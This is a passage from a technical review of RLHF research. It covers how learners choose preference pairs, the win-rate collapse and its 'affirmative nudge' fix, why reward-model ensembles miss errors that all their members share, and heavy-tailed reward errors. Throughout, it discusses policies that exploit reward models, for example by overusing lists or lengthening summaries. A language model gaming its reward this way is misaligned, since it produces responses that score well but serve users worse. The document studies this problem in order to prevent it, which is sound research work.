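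| How the learner chooses a pair | Policy, average of four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Infomax | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Best response under one draw, worst under another | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest quality gap under optimistic bounds | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Double Thompson sampling did worse than random pairs on both measures. It found good responses, as intended, but paired them with each other. The last two rules are instead designed to select pairs with a large difference in quality. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs beat policies trained on 60,000 random ones.

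The last two rows compare random draws with optimism unusually cleanly, because the candidates, judge and uncertainty estimates are the same. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 for the policy and 0.02 for the reward model as noise. By that standard, the two rules tie for the policy, and optimism is slightly better for the reward model. Seeking contrast mattered far more than the choice between randomness and optimism.

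This result depends partly on DPO. Double Thompson sampling did much better with two other training algorithms, IPO and SimPO, but only when the datasets were large. The responses came from a fixed pool of models, not from the policy being trained, so the experiment cannot show whether new labels correct a policy that has begun to exploit its reward model.

### Thompson sampling against an exploratory bonus

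*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) compared SEA with COPO, which adds a larger bonus for kinds of response that have appeared less often. Both methods trained the policy online, with a reward model as the simulated labeller. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Entries with a standard error are averages of three runs, and the others come from single runs.

| Starting model | Before training | Online DPO, passive | COPO (bonus) | SEA (Thompson sampling) |
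|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 8.1 | 8.8 | 11.1 ± 0.5 | 11.5 ± 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 10.1 | 12.9 | 12.5 ± 0.4 | 14.2 ± 0.2 |
| Llama 8B | 29.7 | 40.5 | 38.9 | 44.4 |

SEA clearly outperformed COPO with two of the models and used about 29 per cent fewer labels. Its lead may come partly from a wider choice of responses, because it chose from 20 candidates per prompt, while COPO generated three and passive DPO two. In the Llama 1B experiments, SEA took about 170 GPU-hours, COPO 100 and passive DPO 67. Singhal and colleagues also had to adapt COPO to their setting. On another benchmark, Arena-Hard, the results for the 8-billion-parameter policies overlapped heavily, and the untrained model ranked above two of the trained ones.

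AERO reduces labelling by choosing which prompts to label as well as which responses. Each of 20 reward networks picks the response it scores highest. If the picks are split, AERO sends the prompt to the labeller; otherwise the ensemble supplies the label. With Llama 8B, AERO matched SEA's score using 18,300 labels instead of 27,300. In a test with Llama 1B, sending the same share of prompts to the labeller at random gave lower win rates.

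Newer bonuses might narrow SEA's lead. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that earlier bonuses are hard to estimate from past data, because they average over the current policy's responses, which the data may barely cover. It instead uses the data to compute a bonus for each pair of responses. The corrected bonus of Li and colleagues might also narrow the lead, but they did not test it against Thompson sampling.

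### Draws that also train the policy

SEA also uses random draws to create extra training data. For some pairs of responses, the policy trains on a label from a randomly chosen reward network instead of one from the labeller. Liu and colleagues do this so that the policy keeps producing responses that individual networks rate highly. If the policy learned only from real labels, its candidate responses would reflect the average reward, and choosing among them with a randomly drawn network would explore less.

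Drawing a new network for each label has a somewhat different effect from averaging the networks' predictions. Suppose 16 of 20 networks prefer response A to B. Randomly drawn networks then label A as better 80 per cent of the time, and DPO trained on many such labels would settle on a reward difference of log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. If the average prediction decides every label, A is always labelled as better, and DPO keeps increasing the difference. Labelling with random networks is therefore more cautious where the networks disagree.

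Singhal and colleagues tested both kinds of label with Llama 1B. The results were similar at first, but from about halfway through, labels from the average prediction gave better win rates for most of the remaining run and slightly steadier training. The test covers only the prompts on which the networks mostly agreed, where the choice of label should matter least. Even there, AERO's labels matched the simulated labeller's in only 76 per cent of the 6,381 pairs checked.

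Menet and colleagues tested their ensemble of policies, one for each draw, on searches for proteins, drug molecules and quantum circuits, and on mathematics and programming. In the scientific searches, the ensemble learned from fewer trials than the alternatives. In mathematics and programming, it could reuse old data without the early overfitting that affected ordinary GRPO, which they describe as the same method with a single policy. The learner observed the reward itself in all of these tasks, so the results concern exploration and overfitting to small samples, not exploitation of a learned reward model.

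### Efficient Exploration at Scale

The largest savings so far come from a method that uses no Thompson sampling. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind team that includes three authors of the 2024 experiment, trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. Each round has five steps:

1. For each of 64 prompts, the policy generates 16 responses.
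2. An ensemble of 100 reward networks predicts the outcome of every possible comparison, 120 per prompt.
3. The learner selects the pair for which the predicted probabilities vary most.
4. A simulator built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and trained on real human feedback, chooses between the two responses at random according to the Bradley–Terry formula.
5. The learner updates the reward model and then the policy.

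Each of the 100 networks is the sum of a fixed random network and a trainable one. Training corrects the random part only where there are data, so the networks still disagree elsewhere. A separate network provides the central estimate. Li and colleagues describe such uncertainty estimates as too computationally demanding for large language models, but the added networks increased the number of parameters by well under 5 per cent.

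The selection rule separates epistemic uncertainty from differences in taste. If half of the networks give a response a 90 per cent chance of winning and half give it 10 per cent, the variance of their predictions is 0.16. If they all predict 50 per cent, the variance is zero, although the outcome is just as unpredictable. The rule also gives almost no weight to disagreements that hardly change the predicted chance of winning, such as whether a response's reward lead is 5 or 8.

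The policy trains greedily on the central estimate, with no random draw or bonus. The ensemble affects only which comparisons the reward model learns from. The earlier calculation for held draws supports limiting the ensemble to this role.

Asghari and colleagues compared this method with three others. Offline RLHF collected all its labels on responses from the starting model. Periodic RLHF collected 25,600 labels at a time and then retrained both models from their starting weights. Online RLHF updated both models after every 64 labels but chose pairs at random. On 1,000 new prompts, the researchers measured how often the simulator preferred each trained policy's answer to the starting model's.

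With fewer than 20,000 labels, the exploring method matched the win rate of offline RLHF with 200,000. This is a measured reduction in labels of more than tenfold, even though the offline method had the advantage of keeping its best checkpoint. But online RLHF with random pairs also did much better than offline RLHF, so the choice of pairs accounts for only part of the reduction.

The paper also projects that a million labels would do the work of a billion, a thousandfold saving. This comes from fitting the curve

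win rate = 1 − ½ · (n/a)^(−b)

to each method, where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants, and extending both curves. The projection for offline RLHF goes 5,000 times beyond the largest dataset tested, and the formula assumes that win rates keep rising towards 100 per cent. It is also very sensitive to b. The tenfold and thousandfold figures together imply that b is about 2.2 times as large for the exploring method. If it were 1.9 times as large, the projected saving would be about 340-fold.

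The selection rule is essentially the infomax rule that lost to double Thompson sampling in 2024. It may have succeeded here because the policy kept improving, so fewer labels were wasted on poor responses among the 16 candidates. The results of Liu and colleagues are consistent with this, since selecting by uncertainty alone beat using two draws once they trained the policy. However, Asghari and colleagues did not test double Thompson sampling in the new setting.

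### The win-rate collapse and its cure

Frequent new labels did not by themselves keep training stable. Asghari and colleagues found that earlier online RLHF algorithms "tank", meaning that their win rate collapses after some number of batches. Going back to an earlier checkpoint avoids the collapse and a lower learning rate delays it, but both led to lower win rates than the fix the team eventually found.

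Their training compares a response Y with another response Y′ to the same prompt. It multiplies the gradient of log π(Y) by the signal

p − ½ + ε,

where p is the reward model's predicted probability that Y beats Y′. The small positive constant ε is the cure, which they call an affirmative nudge. Training uses each pair in both orders, so without ε the signals for the two responses add up to zero. With p = 0.7 and, for illustration, ε = 0.05, the signals change from 0.2 and −0.2 to 0.25 and −0.15.

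The paper does not explain why this works, but the formula suggests a reason. Without the nudge from ε, the signals reward only a wider gap between the two log-probabilities. An update that makes both responses less likely is still rewarded if the worse one falls faster, and the lost probability goes to responses that nobody has compared. The nudge discourages such updates. The policy samples each token from its five most likely options, and for randomly sampled responses the nudge raises the total probability of those five on average. The nudge therefore keeps pulling the policy back towards text that the policy produces.

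The algorithm's KL penalty protects less against this drift than the usual one because it measures distance from a moving average of the policy's recent weights, not from a fixed reference policy. This slows the drift but doesn't limit how far the policy can eventually move.

The collapse may not be overoptimisation in the usual sense. Asghari and colleagues report that the win rate fell, but not whether the reward model's score kept rising. The nudge contains no information about which response is better, so its success suggests that unstable updates were at least part of the problem. The nudge could also have reduced exploitation of the reward model by keeping the policy closer to familiar responses.

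Exploration was not necessary to prevent the collapse, because online RLHF with random pairs also avoided it once the nudge was added. No experiment tested whether exploration alone would be enough, since the exploring method also included the nudge. The update rule gives some reason to doubt that it would. Better-chosen comparisons make p more accurate, but without ε the two signals cancel for any value of p, so both responses could become less likely even with a perfect reward model.

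## Errors that every sample shares, and other limits of uncertainty estimates

Random draws, bonuses and penalties all depend on a posterior, which for language models is usually approximated by the disagreement within an ensemble of reward models. If every member makes the same error, the members still agree, so none of these methods can respond to it.

### A shared error of 2

Suppose an ensemble overrates answers written as lists. Each member's score for a list is the true reward, plus a shared error of 2, plus an error of its own with a standard deviation of 0.2. All other answers get correct scores. An equal error on every answer would do no harm, because only differences in reward matter. Lists are actually no better than other answers, the reference policy writes them 5 per cent of the time, and β is 0.5.

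The variance of the scores is 0.04, so the pessimistic formula subtracts σ²/2β = 0.04 from a list's reward and the optimistic formula adds 0.04. The reward of a list is therefore too high by 1.96 under pessimism and by 2.04 under optimism. After training, lists make up the following share of answers:

| Correct reward | Pessimism | Greedy | Thompson sampling (held draws, averaged) | Optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
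| 5% | 72.6% | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.7% |

A random draw would have to fall ten standard deviations below the mean to cancel the error. A variance penalty could cancel it if the multiplier were raised from 1 to 50, but that would also subtract 12.5 from the score of a good answer for which the members' scores have a standard deviation of 0.5.

### Why more reward models do not help

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that as an ensemble of reward models grows, the policy trained on its average score approaches the policy trained on the members' expected score, whether or not that expected score is correct.

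Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate the two kinds of error with a short formula. If J reward models have errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, then

variance of the average's error = σ² · (1 + (J − 1)ρ)/J,

expected disagreement = σ² · (J − 1)(1 − ρ)/J.

With five models and σ = 1, raising the correlation ρ between their errors from 0 to 0.9 increases the expected squared error of their average from 0.2 to 0.92. The expected variance among their predictions falls from 0.8 to 0.08, so the ensemble looks more certain even though its average is less accurate.

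They also prove that it is impossible to detect a shared error from the scores alone. Adding any function h of the response to the true quality and subtracting it from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Five models that overrate lists by 2 therefore produce the same scores as five accurate models would if lists were better by 2. Distinguishing these cases requires evidence from outside the ensemble.

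In the researchers' tests, four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. That implies a correlation of about 0.56 between the models' errors, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. The true equivalent numbers may be somewhat higher, because the researchers measured errors against another learned model, and noise in that model looks like an error that all the others share.

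They also compared ways of combining five models to pick one of 32 answers to school maths problems. The chosen answer was correct 7.5 per cent of the time with the best single model, 10.0 per cent with the average, and 10.8 per cent with either the minimum or a penalty for disagreement. The differences from the average were well within the margin of error. The small language model that wrote the answers got only 3 per cent of its attempts right, so the test could have missed a modest advantage.

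### Different pretraining, same bad habits

Ensemble members should share fewer errors if they have less of their training in common. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with T5 language models of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size, the researchers pretrained five models from scratch, varying only the random seed that set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then turned each one into a reward model five times, with different fine-tuning seeds, so that they could compare ensembles whose members shared their pretraining with ensembles whose members did not.

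The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and summarising news without factual errors. On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models for each task and size were almost equally accurate. But when two of the largest models each picked the best of 16 Reddit summaries, they chose the same one 57 per cent of the time if they shared their pretraining and 40 per cent if they did not.

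The next table shows results for the assistant task with the smallest reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies with several KL coefficients and scored the responses with a larger T5 reward model.

| β | One model | Average of five, same pretraining | Average of five, different pretraining | Average minus standard deviation, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
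| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 | 1.34 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.70 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 | 0.64 |

Training on one reward model amounts to drawing one model and keeping it, as in the experiments of Coste and colleagues. The choice of method hardly mattered under a strong KL penalty, but under a weak one single models did much worse than averages, and averages were far more robust when the models had different pretraining. Penalising disagreement never beat averaging in this table, and at β = 0.1 it did worse than a single model, which suggests that it was too conservative. The differences were much smaller with the largest reward models, and at β = 0.025 the four scores ranged from 2.32 to 2.55.

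None of the ensembles removed the shared flaws. In the assistant data, about 8 per cent of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After training on an ensemble whose members had different pretraining, about half of the policy's responses were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which made factual errors less likely but the summaries less informative. On the assistant task, three of the five members also led to lists in about half of responses when used alone. On the summary tasks, single members changed summary length in the same direction as the ensemble. Training on one randomly chosen member throughout would therefore not have reliably avoided these flaws.

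Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for responses near the boundary between good and bad, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may make the same extrapolation errors. They warn that epistemic neural networks may have the same weakness. These networks later supplied the random draws in several experiments on reducing the number of labels needed.

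The larger model that judges the results may share the flaws too. When the researchers instead judged with PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen the preference data, they found more overoptimisation than with the T5 judge. The gold model in *UMM-RM* was also trained on the same comparisons as the reward models it was meant to check, so its scores may not reveal errors that come from those comparisons.

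### Does uncertainty rise on exploited responses?

Ensemble members disagree more when a policy exploits errors that only some of them make, as in Coste and colleagues' runs with noisy labels. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models agreed less on how to rank responses as training went on, especially with a weak KL penalty. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) argues that policies quickly find responses that some members of an ensemble overrate but others don't, so high disagreement is a sign of unreliable rewards.

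In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, several language models judged maths solutions, and the policy settled on faulty patterns of reasoning that most of the judges endorsed. Low disagreement therefore does not show that a response is safe, although disagreement can still be a useful warning.

A response's distance from familiar ones is a more promising signal. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model, InfoRM, that compresses each response into a short vector. The training objective favours vectors that predict the preference label and carry little other information about the response. They then measure how far a trained policy's responses lie from the reference policy's in this compressed space, using the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the reference responses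 vary little.

GPT-4 labelled responses as exploited if they had faults such as repetition, straying off topic or needless caution. Across four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, exploited responses lay much further from the reference responses than normal ones. The researchers also tracked the share of responses that lay further out than all but 1 per cent of reference responses should. This share stayed low early in training and rose sharply once exploitation began. In an ordinary reward model's internal space, the outliers were not reliably the exploited responses.

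The distance does not depend on disagreement among ensemble members, so it can in principle expose an error that they all share. It may also flag an excellent but unusual answer. GPT-4 checked only for known forms of exploitation.

Miao and colleagues also subtracted a multiple of the distance from the reward during training. GPT-4 compared the resulting policy with one trained on an ensemble average. With Llama 2 7B on helpfulness prompts, it preferred the distance-penalised policy in 51 per cent of comparisons and the ensemble policy in 14 per cent, and the rest were ties. With Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 38 and 20 per cent. Miao and colleagues apparently trained the ensemble policies without a KL penalty, although Coste and colleagues had found that ensemble averages need one.

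### What better uncertainty estimates would change

Better uncertainty estimates would improve penalties more than they would improve random draws. In the list example, suppose we knew that the learner's scores for lists were typically off by about 2, but not in which direction, and so set σ to 2. The pessimistic formula would subtract 4 from the reward of a list, and the policy would write lists only 0.1 per cent of the time. This stops the exploitation but is too conservative, since the right share is 5 per cent. Policies trained on held draws would still write lists about 60 per cent of the time on average, because nearly as many draws raise the inflated score further as lower it. Fresh draws would leave the share at 74 per cent, the same as under the greedy policy.

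### Labels that test a shared error

New labels on the policy's own responses can correct a shared error if the labellers do not share it. In the list example, the ensemble predicts that a list will beat another answer 88 per cent of the time, but labellers would choose the list only half the time. With about seven comparisons between a list and another kind of answer, this gap would equal two standard errors. After training, 38 per cent of randomly chosen pairs would be of this kind, so few labels would be needed.

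Choosing pairs by uncertainty could delay it. The ensemble's members almost agree that the list will win, so their predictions have a variance of only about 0.0004. A rule like the one in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* would pass over this pair for almost any pair on which the members really disagree. Double Thompson sampling tends to compare one list with another, because both draws favour lists, and the result reveals nothing about lists in general. Taking one response from the reference policy, or choosing some pairs at random, would avoid both problems.

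Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving in which choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement did no better than choosing them at random. The later experiments with more varied ensembles did reduce the number of labels needed, but they did not test whether this held for errors that all members shared.

Whether more labels help also depends on the source of the error. Labellers in the assistant data showed no preference for lists, so more of their judgements should correct the reward model's error. Labellers slightly preferred longer summaries. New comparisons could help the reward model learn where extra length stops helping, but if labellers overvalue length, their labels will reinforce the error.

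### Five models give a poor estimate of variance

The remaining limits arise even when the members make separate errors. With K members and normally distributed scores, the estimated variance has a relative error of √(2/(K − 1)), which is 71 per cent for five members, 47 per cent for ten and 14 per cent for 100.

The errors also bias training towards responses whose variance is underestimated, because their penalty is too small. With five ensemble members, the estimate is below half of the true variance about 26 per cent of the time, and below a tenth of it nearly 2 per cent of the time. Among 100 equally uncertain responses, one or two will therefore escape almost the whole penalty by chance, and strong optimisation may push the policy towards them. For other responses the estimate is too high, so the penalty is too large.

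Random draws have one advantage over a penalty, which is that picking a member at random requires no estimate of the variance. But five members can represent only five reward functions. If a good but uncertain response needs a draw at least one standard deviation above the mean, there is a 42 per cent chance that no member provides one. Thompson sampling would then not try that response until new data changed the ensemble. On fixed data, optimising against a single held draw also brings back the optimizer's curse.

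New labels reduce the uncertainty, so a badly estimated penalty matters less, but the relative error stays at 71 per cent with five ensemble members. A larger ensemble reduces that error directly. It takes little extra compute if the members share most of their network, though sharing makes them more likely to have the same errors. No other way of estimating the uncertainty is clearly better. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared several kinds of reward model that estimate their own uncertainty and found that the best one varied between cases. It did not test them in reinforcement learning.

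### Labels that record only the winner

Most preference data record which response won, but not by how much. Hahami and colleagues point out that a response preferred by 51 per cent of people therefore gets the same label as one preferred by 99 per cent, and that Bradley–Terry training on such labels harms calibration. The correct reward differences are 0.04 and 4.6 respectively.

If many people judge similar pairs and the data keep every vote, maximum likelihood recovers both differences despite these hard labels. The labels cause trouble when the data keep only the majority's choice, or when each pair is judged only once and a large network memorises the result. Training then keeps widening the reward difference, even for a pair that divides people almost evenly.

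The training loss does little to limit this. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* warns that a reward model's error can grow without bound even if the model fits the comparisons perfectly. For a correctly ranked pair, a reward lead of 5 gives a loss of 0.007 and a lead of 10 gives a loss near zero, so training barely distinguishes them. But with β = 0.5, the extra 5 multiplies the response's odds by about 22,000.

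All the members of an ensemble learn from the same labels, so they tend to exaggerate the same differences. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, and neither the pessimistic formula nor random draws correct the scale. Under the pessimistic formula, the doubled scores make the policy much more cautious about uncertain responses, so it tends to be over-conservative. With held draws, they widen the gap between the drawn and the true reward, which tends to lead to overoptimisation.

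More labels of the same kind would repeat the problem, but labels that record the strength of a preference could fix it. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains an ensemble to predict the fraction of people who preferred each response, minimising the squared error (the Brier score). *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) reports a related result for ranking language models by their wins against one another: replacing hard labels with estimated probabilities improved the rankings at every number of labels, and helped most when labels were few.

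### Rare, enormous errors

The KL penalty is the main protection in most of the theory, but *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that it can fail completely when reward errors are heavy-tailed. Errors are heavy-tailed if the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t.

Suppose one response in a billion from the reference policy has a reward of at least 1,000 by mistake, and all other rewards are near zero. A policy that produces such responses once in a thousand times raises the average reward by at least 1. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.001 · log(1,000,000), or 0.014. If the tail follows a power law, where the probability of a reward of at least t is 1/t³, the policy can gain as much from errors of a million with a KL divergence of less than 0.00003. By choosing ever larger and rarer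 errors, a policy can reach any average reward with almost no KL divergence. It then behaves almost identically to the reference policy, so its true quality is no better. With an exponential tail, where that probability is e⁻ᵗ, the same gain at t = 1,000 requires a KL divergence of about 1, and choosing larger errors does not reduce it.

In theory, weakening the KL penalty is safe if the errors have light tails and are independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that the optimal policy's true quality then rises without limit as the penalty weakens, if quality has no upper bound.

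Their tests suggest that reward models of the time had light tails. Starling 7B, an open reward model, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 responses from a Llama 2 chat model. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring sequence 1 per cent of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. However, they could search only a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and light-tailed scores suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed too.

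Light-tailed errors can still cause overoptimisation if they depend on a response's true quality. In an example from the paper, true quality is normally distributed and the reward model makes large errors only for responses within one standard deviation of the average. The highest scores go mostly to mediocre responses whose errors happen to raise their scores. As selection gets stronger, the average quality of the selected responses approaches one standard deviation above the mean, although much better responses exist. The paper gives this limit as zero, but selection still favours the best of the mediocre responses. Kwa and colleagues think such dependence explains the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues found.

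Random draws do worse than a variance penalty against heavy-tailed errors that reward models make independently. Suppose one of five models overrates a response by M and the others correctly score it at zero. The average is M/5 and the sample variance is M²/5, so for large M the penalty is far bigger than the average, and the policy avoids the response. If training instead draws one model and keeps it, there is a one in five chance that it is the faulty one, and the policy then optimises the full error. Drawing a new model each time behaves like using the average, which leaves an error of M/5 and a tail as heavy as before. If all five models make the same error, the variance is zero and the penalty does no better than the draws.

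It may take a long time to find these errors by collecting new labels. In the example above, the policy produces the overrated responses once in a thousand times, and with larger errors it could be once in a million, so randomly chosen comparisons would rarely include them. Sending the highest-scoring responses to labellers would find them sooner. When an overrated response loses even one comparison, the correction to the reward model is strong, because the model had given that result a probability close to zero.

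Limiting the reward to a fixed range removes the heavy tail without any new labels and protects every method equally. Kwa and colleagues caution that this can introduce new errors when the true rewards are heavy-tailed, as with profits from trading shares. A limit also has no effect on a moderate error that every ensemble member shares. If rewards could range only from −3 to 3, a policy trained on an ensemble that overrated lists by 2 could still use lists in most of its answers.
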